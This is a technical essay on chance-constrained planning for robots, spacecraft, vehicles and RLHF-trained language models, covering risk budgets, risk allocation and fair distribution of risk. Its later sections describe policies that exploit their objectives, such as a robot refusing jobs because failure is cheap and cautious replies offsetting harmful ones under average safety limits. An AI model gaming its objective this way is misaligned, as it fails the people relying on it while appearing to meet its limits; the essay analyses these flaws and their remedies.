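The robot randomises only at the start. Larger problems with a single chance constraint also need randomisation in at most one state, because a corner solution of the linear program has at most as many positive variables as constraints. If the policy visits n states, there are n flow equations and one chance constraint, so at most n + 1 variables are positive. Each visited state needs one of these for its action, which leaves at most one to give a single state a second action.

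If the policy from a corner solution fails with probability below Δ, the unused budget counts as a positive variable and takes the last place, so the policy is deterministic. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses the same count for a different measure of risk and also finds at most one randomised state.

An optimal policy under L limits randomises in up to L states (Krishnamurthy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2015). *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) cites a related theorem by Feinberg and Rothblum, in which the planner chooses at random, before the run, among L + 1 deterministic policies, each differing from the next in exactly one state. With one limit, the two policies differ in only one state, so an engineer can compare them to see which decision the random choice affects.

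The probability of choosing a policy before the run can differ from the probability of choosing its action on each visit to the state. Suppose one policy visits the state once per run and the other visits it twice on average. Following each policy in half of all runs uses the first policy's action 0.5 times per run on average and the second's once. A policy that randomises on each visit must therefore take the first policy's action with probability 1/3 to achieve the same cost and failure probability.

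### When the cheapest policy is already safe enough

Some policies use only part of the permitted risk. In the simplest case, the policy that would minimise cost without the limit already satisfies it. With Δ = 0.08, the parcel robot always takes the short route and fails with probability 0.05. Permitting more risk would not reduce the cost, so the price is zero.

When λ = 0, the policy is not guaranteed to be the safest one available at that cost. If two policies both have the minimum cost and fail with probabilities 0.01 and 0.05, both are optimal under a limit of 0.08, and a planner that considers only cost may return either. Schmid and colleagues suggest solving with a very small positive λ, which favours the safer policy. They show that this raises the cost above the minimum by at most λ times the gain in success probability, so with λ = 0.01 the extra cost is at most 0.01.

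### When the planner may not randomise

Deterministic policies can be separate points on the trade-off curve between cost and failure probability, and the limit may fall in a gap between them. But if the curve has no straight pieces, then according to Schmid and colleagues a single deterministic policy lies exactly on the limit. This can happen when a controller can adjust its speed or direction continuously and so trade risk for cost in very small steps. Schmid and colleagues expect gaps to reappear in planners that compute one fixed sequence of controls in advance, and suggest that mixing several sequences could close them.

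Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, accept gaps between the risk levels their policies can achieve. They use only deterministic policies because these are efficient to compute and make the agent's behaviour predictable. Their learning algorithm starts with the safest policy it can find and gives cost more and more weight until the risk exceeds the limit. Because the risk changes in jumps, the last policy within the limit usually leaves some of the permitted risk unused.

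If the policy for penalty λ fails with probability r, using the rest of the permitted risk Δ lowers the cost by at most λ(Δ − r), according to the bound that Ono and colleagues use in their search. If this product is small, looking for a policy that uses the rest is not worth the effort.

### When the planner overestimates the risk

A planner may also keep an upper bound on the failure probability within Δ, instead of the failure probability itself. The bound can reach Δ while the true failure probability is still well below Δ.

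The method of Ono and colleagues limits the expected number of steps spent in a forbidden region, so it counts a failure that lasts several steps several times. Schmid and colleagues measured how much this approximation raises the policy's cost, using a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed on a map where the lowest-cost positions are forbidden. With a required success probability of 0.6, the policy had a cost of 4,122 under exact calculation and 5,822 under the approximation. Part of this difference arises after the vehicle has failed, because further steps in the forbidden region do not increase an exactly calculated failure probability.

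With a required success probability of only 0.1, the costs were 1,522 and 4,113. A third version, which used the approximation to choose policies but then calculated their failure probabilities exactly, produced a policy with a cost of 3,330. Most of the extra cost therefore came from optimising the approximation, and the rest came from misjudging the finished policy's failure probability.

The approximation can rank policies wrongly. In an example from the same paper, a task lasts three steps and two policies cost the same. One enters the forbidden region at the first step with probability 0.1 and stays there. The other enters it only at the last step, with probability 0.2. Their penalties are 0.3λ and 0.2λ, so the planner chooses the policy that fails twice as often, however large λ becomes. In another test, a fishery had to keep its stock above 13 units for 100 steps with probability at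 least 0.75. An exact calculation found a policy that met this requirement, but no policy met the same limit on the summed risk. The error disappears as the success probability approaches 1, so it matters least for strict limits that the system can achieve.

Planners for continuous systems face a similar problem. Riccardi and colleagues divide the space into cells and calculate only an interval for each transition probability. They certify the success probability for the worst values in those intervals. For each setting of their method, they use the certified value as the threshold, so the policy appears to use all of the permitted risk, but its actual failure probability may be much lower.

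In one of their tests, a car must climb a hill. When they gave the controller a small range of permitted inputs at each step, the certified success probability fell from 0.991 to 0.987 and the average cost over 100 simulations fell from 192.80 to 90.96. The policy at 0.991 had ignored cost altogether, so this comparison doesn't show how much cost the added risk saves. Widening the range further lowered the certified probability to 0.744, but the extra permitted risk didn't reduce the average cost, which rose slightly to 92.38.

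### How much risk a path planner used

Ono and colleagues tested their algorithm on a grid of 100 by 100 cells with five rectangular obstacles. A robot had 50 steps to reach a goal, and random disturbances pushed it off course. They computed a policy for each of three risk limits and then simulated each policy 10,000 times.

| Limit on failure | Failure rate in simulation | Share of budget used | Summed risk computed by the planner |
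|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.05% | 81% | 8.70% |
| 1% | 0.81% | 81% | 0.95% |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 60% | 0.09% |

At the 10% limit, 1.3 percentage points remained unused because the planner returned a deterministic policy and its search stopped at a set tolerance. The summed risk exceeded the simulated failure rate by a further 0.65 points, which the paper attributes to Boole's inequality. The simulated rate in the last row is less certain because 0.06% is only six failures in 10,000 runs, and a policy with a true failure probability of 0.09% could easily produce six by chance.

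The robot gained very little from this risk. Missing the goal added 1 to the cost, while each unit of path length added 0.00001. On a separate set of 100 random maps, loosening the limit from 0.01% to 1% shortened the planned path from 87.21 to 82.58 units on average, but the total cost fell only from 0.88556 to 0.88551. The limit still determined how much risk the planner took, as the proof implies it will however small the saving.

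### Landing on Mars

In their second experiment, Ono and colleagues plan a landing at East Margaritifer on Mars, using a map two kilometres square with a resolution of one metre. The lander corrects its course three times, by up to 3,000, 20 and 6 metres, and each correction has a random error. Landing on a steep slope or a rock counts as failure. The cost is the length of the rover's shortest drive from its landing point to a specified number of the nine science targets.

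| Limit on failure | Failure probability | Share of budget used | Expected drive | Price of risk λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990% | 99% | 637.81 m | 725.2 m |
| 0.1% | 0.0160% | 16% | 644.82 m | 801.0 m |
| 0.01% | 0.0094% | 94% | 645.54 m | 910.5 m |

At the 1% and 0.01% limits, the policy uses nearly all of the permitted failure probability. At the 0.1% limit it uses less than a sixth, because there is a gap in the failure probabilities of the deterministic policies obtained by varying λ. The lander can aim near a science target labelled D, where the expected drive is shorter, or near target E, where there are fewer obstacles. The best aiming point is near D when λ is below about 800 and near E when it is higher. The failure probability drops suddenly when the aim moves from D to E, and no value of λ gives a policy that fails with probability 0.1%. The algorithm has to return a policy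 that meets the limit, so it chooses one with λ just above the value where the drop occurs.

Using the rest of the permitted risk would shorten the expected drive by only about 0.67 metres, which is the unused probability (0.001 − 0.00016) multiplied by 801.0 metres per unit of probability. Choosing at random between the policies in the first two rows, with probability 0.086 for the 1% policy and the 0.1% policy otherwise, would give a failure probability of 0.1% and shorten the expected drive by about 0.6 metres. Few mission managers would choose a landing site at random for so small a saving.

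Raising the limit across its whole range, from 0.01% to 1%, shortened the drive by only 7.73 metres out of about 645, but made losing the lander roughly a hundred times more likely.

The value of λ explains why the planner accepted this exchange. At λ = 725.2 metres, a failed landing counts the same as 725 metres of extra driving, so the planner accepts one more percentage point of risk whenever doing so shortens the expected drive by more than 7.25 metres. This value follows from the 1% limit, the terrain and the positions of the targets; nobody chose it as the value of a lander. Whether it is acceptable is for whoever sets the limit to decide. Because the curve is convex, stricter limits give a higher λ, but even at 0.01% a lost lander counts for less than a kilometre of driving.

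The actual penalty for a crash may be even smaller, depending on how the model counts the drive after a crash. Ono and colleagues describe the forbidden ground as flat areas with a cost of λ, which suggests that a crashed lander incurs λ and no drive. A crash would then be only about 80 metres worse than an average successful landing at the 1% limit, and most of the 7.73-metre saving would come from rovers that never drove. Among successful landings alone, the expected drive would be about 644.2 metres at the 1% limit and 645.6 metres at the 0.01% limit, a saving of 1.4 metres.

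## Finding where the policy takes its risk

In the Mars landing, the penalty on risk determined whether the lander aimed near target D or target E. A policy that faces several hazards in one run applies the same penalty at each, so it takes risk at the hazards where each unit of risk reduces cost the most, and the total failure probability does not show which hazards these are.

### The same price at every hazard

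Suppose the parcel robot has two crossings on its route, A and B, and can avoid each with a detour. Crossing A saves 10 and adds 0.05 to the failure probability, while crossing B saves 6 and adds 0.02. The risk budget is 0.02, and the robot may choose at random, so it can take any fraction of either risk.

Crossing A saves 10 / 0.05 = 200 per unit of risk, and crossing B saves 6 / 0.02 = 300. Giving the whole risk budget of 0.02 to B saves 6. An equal split, with 0.01 for each crossing, saves 2 + 3 = 5. Giving the whole budget to A saves only 4, even though A has the larger total saving.

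| Budget | Risk at A | Risk at B | Saving | Price of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 3 | 300 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 6 | 200 to 300 |
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 10 | 200 |
| 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 16 | 0 |

The table adds the two risks, which by Boole's inequality can only overstate the failure probability.

The general rule follows from moving a little risk from one hazard to another. Let Sᵢ(δᵢ) be the most that the policy can save at hazard i with a share δᵢ of the budget, and let Sᵢ′ be the saving per unit of risk at that point. Moving a small amount ε from hazard i to hazard j changes the total saving by about

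ε (Sⱼ′ − Sᵢ′).

At the optimum, no such move can lower the cost. If both hazards have some risk to give up and could use more, risk can move in either direction, so Sᵢ′ and Sⱼ′ must be equal. Their common value is the price of risk λ. Giving risk to a hazard that has none would save at most λ per unit, and the last unit given to a hazard that has all the risk it can use saves at least λ. In the third row of the table, A has only part of the risk it could use, so λ equals its saving of 200 per unit, while B has all the risk it can use and saves 300 per unit.

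Usually each additional unit of risk allocated to a hazard saves less than the one before, and the optimal policy then divides the risk budget among the hazards. For example, a racing car might save 30√δ seconds at a corner and 10√δ seconds on a straight by accepting a failure probability of δ there, with a total budget of 0.01. The savings per additional unit of risk are 15/√δ at the corner and 5/√δ on the straight. They are equal when the corner gets nine times as much risk as the straight, 0.009 against 0.001. The car then saves 3.16 seconds, compared with 2.83 seconds under an equal split.

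In an MDP, the rule applies to each decision. Let C and r be the expected further cost and the execution risk after an action, if the policy continues optimally at price λ. The policy prefers a riskier action to a safer one when

(C_safe − C_risky) / (r_risky − r_safe) > λ,

and it can randomise between them only when the two sides are equal. For the earlier robot with only two routes, both sides equal 200, which is why it randomises.

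### Moving risk between steps

Planners for continuous motion often need to give each time step an explicit share of the permitted failure probability, because this turns a probabilistic problem into a deterministic one. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, illustrate how to divide the risk with a racing car that must reach the finish as fast as possible and may hit a wall with probability at most 0.1%. The driver's safety margin should be narrow at the corner, where going close to the wall shortens the path, and wide elsewhere, because going equally close on the straight gains almost nothing.

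If the car's position error is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a share δ corresponds to a margin of σ Φ⁻¹(1 − δ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Dividing a limit of 0.1% equally over 20 steps gives each step a share of 0.00005 and a margin of 3.89σ. Each further unit of risk narrows the margin by less than the one before, so giving the corner ten times as much risk reduces its margin by only 15%, to 3.29σ.

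Ono and Williams' algorithm, Iterative Risk Allocation, looks for good shares by trial:

1. Divide the budget equally among the steps.
2. Turn each share into a margin and find the cheapest path that respects all the margins.
3. Wherever the path stays clear of the margin, calculate the actual failure probability q at that step and cut the share from δ to αδ + (1 − α)q, with α between 0 and 1.
4. Add up the freed risk and divide it equally among the steps where the path touches the margin.
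5. Repeat from step 2 until the cost stops falling noticeably.

For example, a budget of 0.001 could be split equally between just two steps, one at the corner and one on the straight, so that each starts with 0.0005. The path touches the margin at the corner, but on the straight it runs down the middle of the track, where its actual risk is 0.0001. With α = 0.5, the straight's share drops to 0.0003 and the corner's rises to 0.0007. If the actual risk on the straight stays the same, the next round gives 0.0002 and 0.0008, and the shares approach 0.0001 and 0.0009.

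The cost never rises from one round to the next, because step 3 removes only risk that the current path does not use, and step 4 only loosens the margins that constrain it. But the algorithm does not compare savings, so it can stop far from the optimum once every step of the path uses its full share. At the two crossings, it would start with 0.01 each, find both shares fully used and stop at a saving of 5 instead of 6. Ono and Williams say that their algorithm may miss the global optimum. Users can compare the saving per unit of risk at the steps that touch their margins, and move risk by hand if the savings differ widely.

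In *Iterative Risk Allocation*, their course notes on the algorithm, Ayton and Levine (2016) count a share as fully used when the actual risk is within a small tolerance of it. Their version also stops if no step uses its full share, since more risk would not help at any step.

Finding the first path can also be difficult. It must respect every individual margin, and in a cramped space an equal split of the risk may allow no such path even though another split would. Dai, Schaffert and colleagues (2018) encountered this problem with robot arms in *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots*. Their planner first finds a path without accounting for noise and estimates the collision risk at each point. It then gives the unused risk to the points that exceed their shares and plans again.

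A planner can also divide the permitted failure probability among fewer constraints. To miss a rectangular obstacle, a vehicle only has to stay on the outer side of one of the four edges. In *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees*, Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour (2021) prove that the planner only has to assign risk to one edge per obstacle at each time step. With rectangular obstacles, this makes each share in an equal split four times as large, without any further optimisation.

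### Buying risk at a common price

When several vehicles share one budget, they can find the allocation without a central planner. Ono and Williams (2009), in *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems*, treat risk as a good that the vehicles buy. At a price p per unit, vehicle i chooses the amount Δᵢ that minimises

Jᵢ(Δᵢ) + p Δᵢ,

where Jᵢ is its lowest cost at that level of risk. If the vehicles together ask for more than the budget, the price goes up, and if they ask for less, it goes down. When demand equals the budget, every vehicle that takes part of the risk it could use saves exactly p on its last unit. This is the rule from the two crossings again, and p is the price of risk.

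In one example, two aircraft fight a forest fire: a tanker drops water while an observer watches the fire. The mission fails if either aircraft is lost, and the probability of failure may be at most 0.1%. Both aircraft work better at low altitude, where the risk of loss is higher. The tanker gains more from flying low, so the policy allots it most of the permitted risk and keeps the observer high.

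In simulations with eight agents, the market found the allocation in an average of 37.5 seconds, compared with 318.5 seconds for a central planner. This speed depends on Brent's method, since adjusting the price in proportion to excess demand took 797.8 seconds. Ono later used Brent's method for the Mars landing.

The market works only if demand changes continuously with the price. If the crossings belonged to two robots and the budget were 0.01, the robot at B would demand 0.02 at any price just below 300 and nothing just above it. Only a price of 300 could balance the market, and at that price the robot would be indifferent between all amounts from 0 to 0.02. The market also requires that no vehicle's choice restrict another's, which rules out aircraft that must stay clear of each other.

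### What better allocation gains

Ono and Williams tested Iterative Risk Allocation on a simulated underwater vehicle that maps the floor of Monterey Bay. The vehicle had to fly as low as possible for 20 steps of five seconds, with at most a 0.05 probability of hitting the seafloor. An older method that spreads risk uniformly kept an average altitude of 99.3 metres and failed in fewer than one run in 100,000. With Iterative Risk Allocation, the average altitude fell to 55.2 metres and the failure probability rose to 0.037. The plan took much of its risk at the top of an underwater mountain, where the safety margin kept the whole path high. The older method also used a much looser bound on the total risk, so better allocation explains only part of the difference.

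*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) gives a cleaner comparison. In it, Ono, Williams and Blackmore describe a planner called p-Sulu. They tested the solver inside it on 100 maps, each with a randomly placed square obstacle, and limited the failure probability to 0.01. With equal shares of that limit, the vehicle failed with an average probability of 0.00022 at a cost of 0.726. With optimised shares, it failed with probability 0.0096 at a cost of 0.666. A variant that ignored the effect of feedback control reached a cost of 0.672, so most of the saving came from the allocation. Planning took 55 seconds with optimised shares, compared with 0.4 seconds with equal shares.

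The cost fell by 8%, and failures became 44 times as frequent, from about one run in 4,600 to one in 104. Both plans stay within the limit of 0.01. Engineers who call the first plan "conservative" are assuming that the limit is the risk they want. If they chose 0.01 only as an upper bound, they may prefer the first plan despite its higher cost.

The trade was worse still in a spacecraft docking problem. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (Pilipovsky and Tsiotras, 2020) plans both the average path of a spacecraft and the spread of its possible positions around that path. The craft must stay within the line of sight of its target for 15 steps, with a failure probability of at most 0.03. Optimising the shares raised the true failure probability from 0.0123 to 0.02998 and lowered the cost only slightly. It also widened the spread of final positions, but kept it within the required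 bound.

Shares matter even when the planner does not optimise them. Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, derives margins from data instead of assuming a normal distribution. A simple model predicts a system's output over four steps, and 120 trial predictions show how large its errors are at each step. Using the largest of the 120 errors as the margin permits little risk at that step, while using the fourth largest permits more. The controller then applies the largest constant input that keeps the predicted output, plus the margin, below 0.7. Calafiore divided the same total budget of 0.22 in three ways:

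| Shares for steps 1 to 4 | Average input | Average violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 | 0.3491 | 0.0174 |
| 0.055 each | 0.3331 | 0.0123 |
| 0.07, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04 | 0.2373 | 0.0025 |

The output starts at 0.1 and rises, so it comes closest to the limit at the last steps, and risk assigned to the first step is of no use. The allocation in the last row puts the widest margin at step 4, which holds the input back and makes violations seven times rarer than in the first row. All three violation probabilities are below a tenth of the budget, partly because the margins cover errors in both directions but only upward errors can break the limit. An engineer cannot tell from the total of 0.22 alone which of these controllers is running.

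### Locating the risk in a finished policy

For an MDP, the linear program already contains the information needed. If a run ends at its first failure, the failure probability is

P(fail) = Σ y(s, a) d(s, a),

where y is the occupation measure and d(s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads directly to a dead end. Each term is the part of the failure probability that arises in one state under one action, and sorting the terms shows where the robot falls. To split the total by time as well, replace y(s, a) with the probability of taking action a in state s at step t.

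An accident may happen somewhere other than where the policy made the decision that led to it. Suppose the parcel robot's short route leads to a stairwell where it can no longer turn back and falls with probability 0.05. The formula assigns the whole 0.02 to the stairwell, but the robot cannot lower the risk there. It accepted the risk at the start, when it chose the short route.

A second formula finds the decisions. Let m(s) be the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from state s. This is 1 − v(s), where v is the highest achievable probability of success. Then

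P(fail) − m(s₀) = Σ y(s, a) [Σ P(s′ | s, a) m(s′) − m(s)],

where s₀ is the initial state and the inner sum runs over s′. The bracket is the expected rise in unavoidable risk when the policy takes action a. Along any run, m starts at m(s₀) and ends at 1 after a failure or 0 after a success, so the expected changes add up to the left-hand side. In the stairwell, m is 0.05 before the crossing and 0.05 on average after it, so the bracket is zero. At the start, taking the short route raises m from 0 to 0.05, and the robot does so in 40% of runs, which accounts for the full 0.02.

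The term m(s₀) is the risk no policy could avoid, and the rest is risk the policy adds to reduce cost. Safety reviewers need both figures because a stricter limit would reduce only the second.

When runs branch on conditions such as the weather or a blocked corridor, the total failure probability is the sum of P(branch) × P(fail | branch) over all branches. If the corridor is blocked in one run out of ten, a policy that fails in 20% of those runs and never fails when the corridor is open has a total failure probability of 2%. That figure is correct across all runs, but someone waiting for a parcel on a day when the corridor is blocked faces a 20% chance of failure.

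In planners with explicit shares, comparing each share with the actual risk is enough. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras plot both for every step and each boundary of the docking region. The optimised plan assigns most of its risk to the right and top boundaries, which the spacecraft follows closely for most of the approach. With equal shares, the actual risk is far below the allotted risk.

### When a grave failure counts the same as a mild one

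Every violation of the formula counts as one failure, so the rule doesn't account for how bad the violation is. Suppose failure at crossing A means that the robot gets stuck and doesn't deliver the parcel, while failure at crossing B means that it falls onto someone on the stairs. The numbers are unchanged, so the optimal policy still gives the whole budget to B.

Adding the harm to the cost can change this. If a fall at B costs an extra d, the saving there drops from 300 to 300 − d per unit of risk. Once d exceeds 100, A becomes the better place to take the risk. But someone then has to assign a number to an injury, which the limit was meant to avoid.

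Alternatively, the grave failure can have its own, stricter limit. The p-Sulu planner accepts several limits in one plan. In an example by Ono, Williams and Blackmore, a small aircraft flies passengers from Provincetown to Bedford by way of a scenic region. It may fail to follow this itinerary with probability up to 1%, but it may enter a no-fly zone or a storm with probability at most 0.0001%. The planner cannot use the 1% allowance for a shortcut through the storm, however much time that would save. Phases of a mission can also have separate limits. For example, a delivery drone that would otherwise take nearly all its risk while landing among people can have a separate limit for the landing.

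The same problem occurs on a smaller scale within each limit, because clipping the edge of a no-fly zone counts as much toward the 0.0001% as flying into the centre of a storm.

### Who bears the risk

A car that minimises its own accident risk may increase the risk to people around it. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that passengers prefer cars that protect them no matter what, which gives manufacturers a reason to shift risk to pedestrians and cyclists. Their planner calculates each road user's risk separately, multiplying the probability of a collision by the estimated harm. They estimate harm from speeds, masses, the angle of impact and whether the person is inside a vehicle, and deliberately leave out age and gender.

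The planner first looks for trajectories that keep risk below a maximum acceptable level, and allows others only if none exists. Among the acceptable ones, it weighs risk against comfort and travel time. The risk part has four terms:

- the average risk of all road users
- the average difference in risk between pairs of road users
- the greatest possible harm to anyone, however improbable
- a reduction for risk to people who bear responsibility for the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules

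For example, one trajectory might expose three people to a risk of 1 each, in some small unit, while another exposes them to risks of 0, 0 and 2.7. The second has the lower average, 0.9 against 1, so a planner that minimises total risk chooses it and puts all the risk on one person. The second term, the average difference between pairs, is 0 for the first trajectory and 1.8 for the second. With equal weights, the two terms add up to 1 for the first trajectory and 2.7 for the second, so the planner chooses the first.

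The same term can also make things worse for some people without helping anyone. If three people's risks are 0.5, 0.5 and 1 instead of 1, 1 and 1, two people are safer and nobody is less safe, yet the average-risk and equality terms add up to 1 in both cases. If equality has any more weight than average risk, these terms favour risks of 1, 1 and 1. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that no single principle is sufficient, and different societies can choose different weights, but someone still has to check that the chosen weights do not produce such results.

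The third term accounts for severity by measuring the greatest possible harm. A likely scratch and an unlikely death can have the same score when probability is multiplied by harm, but they differ on this term.

People can also disagree about how large a risk is. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes an automated car that cuts in front of a slower one. The manoeuvre may be objectively safe, and the automated car calculates a low risk, but the slower car's passengers may feel in danger. The paper's planner can minimise risk from any road user's perspective, and the risk for others generally differs from the risk the automated car calculates for itself. A chance constraint on the automated car's own collisions therefore limits only the risk it calculates for itself.

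A limit on the overall failure probability also does not control how failures are divided between groups. Suppose a delivery service makes half its trips to a northern district and half to a southern one, and may fail in 2% of all trips. If detours are expensive only in the north, the cheapest policy can fail in 4% of trips there and in none in the south. A separate 2% limit for each district prevents this, but the service loses whatever it saved by concentrating its failures.

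### Limits on average safety in language models

A related problem arises in training language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which guides the model with scores learned from human judgements. Some methods maximise a helpfulness score while requiring a separate harm score, averaged over all prompts, to be at most zero. Safe replies have negative harm scores, so a very cautious reply that scores −1 can offset a harmful one that scores 1, and the two together satisfy the limit.

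This is looser than a chance constraint. A successful run counts as zero failures however cautious it is, so it cannot offset a failure in another run.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) lists "safety compensation" among the pitfalls of such average limits. Its method requires the average of max(C, 0) to be zero. This counts negative scores as zero, so a cautious reply can no longer offset a harmful one. In the paper's experiments, SafeRLHF, an earlier method with the ordinary average limit, did not make models safe enough. Offsetting could explain that result, but so could other weaknesses in training, and the low overall level of safety does not show which was responsible.

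*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) averages the scores first and penalises the average only if it exceeds the limit. For the two replies with scores of 1 and −1, that penalty is zero, while averaging max(C, 0) gives 0.5. The paper rejects a limit on every reply because training would then depend on the worst violation and become brittle. Its penalty therefore lets caution on one prompt offset harm on another.

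## Preventing policies that fail on purpose because failure is cheap

The failures described so far are accidents that a policy accepts to reduce cost, but a policy can also fail on purpose. In many models, a run stops adding cost once it has failed, so a planner that minimises average cost may choose early failure just to keep the total low. *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, 2026) calls this a failure-seeking bias.

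### A robot that refuses jobs

Suppose the parcel robot has a third action, staying at the dock, which costs 0 but always fails because the parcel never arrives. If only the long route is open and the permitted failure probability Δ is 0.02, the minimum-cost policy stays at the dock for 2% of jobs and delivers the rest. This lowers the expected cost from 20 to 0.98 × 20 = 19.6. The robot could deliver every parcel, but the policy uses all of Δ because each job it skips saves the full cost of a delivery.

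With both routes open, the robot does not refuse any jobs until Δ exceeds 0.05, because the short route saves 200 per unit of risk and a refusal saves at most 20. With Δ = 0.10, it either takes the short route or refuses. If x is the share of jobs it refuses, then

x + 0.05 (1 − x) = 0.10,

so x is about 0.053 and the expected cost is 10 (1 − x) = 9.47. Without the option of staying at the dock, the robot would fail in 5% of runs at a cost of 10.

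Allowing refusals also makes policies more likely to use up their risk budget. The original robot left part of any limit above 0.05 unused. Once it can refuse jobs, its lowest-cost policy without a limit is to refuse every job, at zero cost. Every limit Δ below 1 then binds, and a robot that may randomise fails with probability exactly Δ. At Δ = 0.08, it refuses about 3.2% of jobs.

An engineer can use the price of risk to look for this behaviour. The price is 200 when the robot is choosing between the two routes, but 20, the cost of one delivery, when it can only refuse or take the long route. If the price of risk is no higher than the cost of a typical run, the policy may well be refusing work. The engineer can also search the finished policy for single actions that raise the lowest achievable failure probability from near 0 to 1. Taking the short route raises it only to 0.05.

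Deleting the "stay at the dock" action helps only if the robot has no other low-cost way to fail. If there is a stairwell beside the dock, the robot can drive into it at a cost of 1 and save almost as much as it would by staying at the dock.

### How a worse policy can have a lower average cost

Roche and her or his co-authors' smallest example has two policies.

 The safe policy always reaches the goal, at a total cost of 20. The risky policy starts with an action that costs 5. With probability 0.4 it then continues along a path that brings the total to 25, and with probability 0.6 it enters a dead end. A failed run also incurs a penalty of 10, so the risky policy's expected cost is

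0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × (5 + 10) = 19.

A planner that minimises expected cost therefore selects the risky policy, although that policy fails more often and costs more when it succeeds. Its expected cost is lower only because its failures come early. The penalty would have to exceed 11.67 for the safe policy to have the lower expected cost.

A chance constraint limits this effect but does not remove it. With p = 0.98, the minimum-cost policy takes the risky action in one run out of 30, which uses the whole risk budget. The expected cost falls from 20 to 19.97, but the average cost of successful runs rises to 20.07.

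The bias can arise in practical planners. *An Anytime Algorithm for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2021) plans aircraft routes to minimise expected cost over a fixed number of steps while limiting the probability of entering undesirable states. The algorithm quickly finds a cautious route that meets the limit, then improves it while time allows. As Roche and colleagues point out, cost stops accumulating when the aircraft enters an undesirable state, so the objective still rewards failure. *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path* (Alyassi and Khonji, 2023) applies this type of model to self-driving cars.

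The effect is larger when failing brings a gain. *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) gives an example with two policies. The first reaches the goal with probability 0.95 at an expected cost of 1.1. The second starts with an action that has a cost of −1 and reaches the goal with probability only 0.05. A planner without a limit on failure chooses the second policy because its expected cost is lower, at −0.9.

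### Charging for failure

The most direct remedy is to add a penalty D to the cost of every failed run. If only the long route is open, the parcel robot stops refusing jobs once D exceeds 20. With both routes open, it stops once D exceeds 10.53, where refusing has the same expected cost as taking the short route and sometimes falling. But when D exceeds 200, the robot always takes the long route, whatever failure probability is permitted.

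When the penalty D is between 20 and 200, it prevents refusals while the limit controls accidents. With D = 50 and Δ = 0.02, the robot never refuses a job and takes the short route in 40% of runs, as it did before it could refuse. The suitable range for D depends on the jobs. If a new customer lives so far away that a delivery costs 300, the robot again gains by refusing as many of those jobs as the limit permits.

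A fixed penalty also has a less obvious flaw. Kolobov and colleagues describe a state with a single action, which costs ε(D + 1) and reaches the goal with a small probability ε. Otherwise it leads to a dead end. The expected cost from this state is

ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε,

which is more than the cost of being in a dead end, although success is still possible. Raising D does not help, because the difference is always ε. In their finite-penalty model, fSSPUDE, the agent therefore gives up and pays D whenever the expected cost of continuing would be D or more. This makes refusal an explicit part of the model, at a known price. With D = 15 and only the long route open, the parcel robot would refuse every job if it had no limit on failure.

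No single penalty suits every problem. Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, prove that for any penalty D there is an MDP in which the planner prefers the less reliable of two policies. Suppose that D = 100, and that one action always reaches the goal at a cost of 150, while another costs 40 and succeeds half the time. The planner can give up for a penalty of 100, so the first option counts as 100 instead of 150. The second has an expected cost of 40 + 0.5 × 100 = 90, so the planner chooses it.

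Designers of learning agents must also choose how to penalise failure. *Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Pereira and de Barros, 2026) presents two learning algorithms, one that uses a finite penalty and one that puts success first. In tests on grids and symbolic planning problems, both reached the goal more reliably than standard methods that discount future costs.

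### Putting success first

A planner can rule out deliberate failure by considering only the policies with the highest achievable probability of success. Two versions of this rule compare the costs of those policies differently. Teichteil-Königsbuch's S3P, short for "stochastic safest and shortest path", averages cost over successful runs only. *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* (Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux, 2017) presents the min-cost given max-prob criterion, which also counts the costs of failed runs before they reach a dead end.

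S3P and min-cost given max-prob can select different policies when failure is unavoidable. Suppose two policies both succeed with probability 0.9, the highest possible. Under the first, every run costs 20, including those that fail. Under the second, successful runs cost 21 and failed runs end at once at no cost, for an average of 18.9. S3P selects the first policy because its successful runs cost less, while min-cost given max-prob selects the second because its average cost is lower. Low-cost failures can therefore affect the choice under min-cost given max-prob, but they cannot lower the probability of success.

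Like any rule that maximises the probability of success, both versions choose a safer policy whenever one exists, however much it adds to the cost, and so leave the risk budget unused. In Freire and Delgado's example, a person crossing a river above a waterfall has to walk 10,000 metres upstream to a bridge, even if swimming across at 9,000 metres would be almost as safe.

### Giving success a value of its own

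Freire and Delgado's alternative is GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantics). It gives a run with total cost C a utility u(C), which falls as cost rises but stays between U_min and U_max, and adds K if the run succeeds. If K is greater than U_max − U_min, every successful run has a higher utility than every failed one, whatever their costs.

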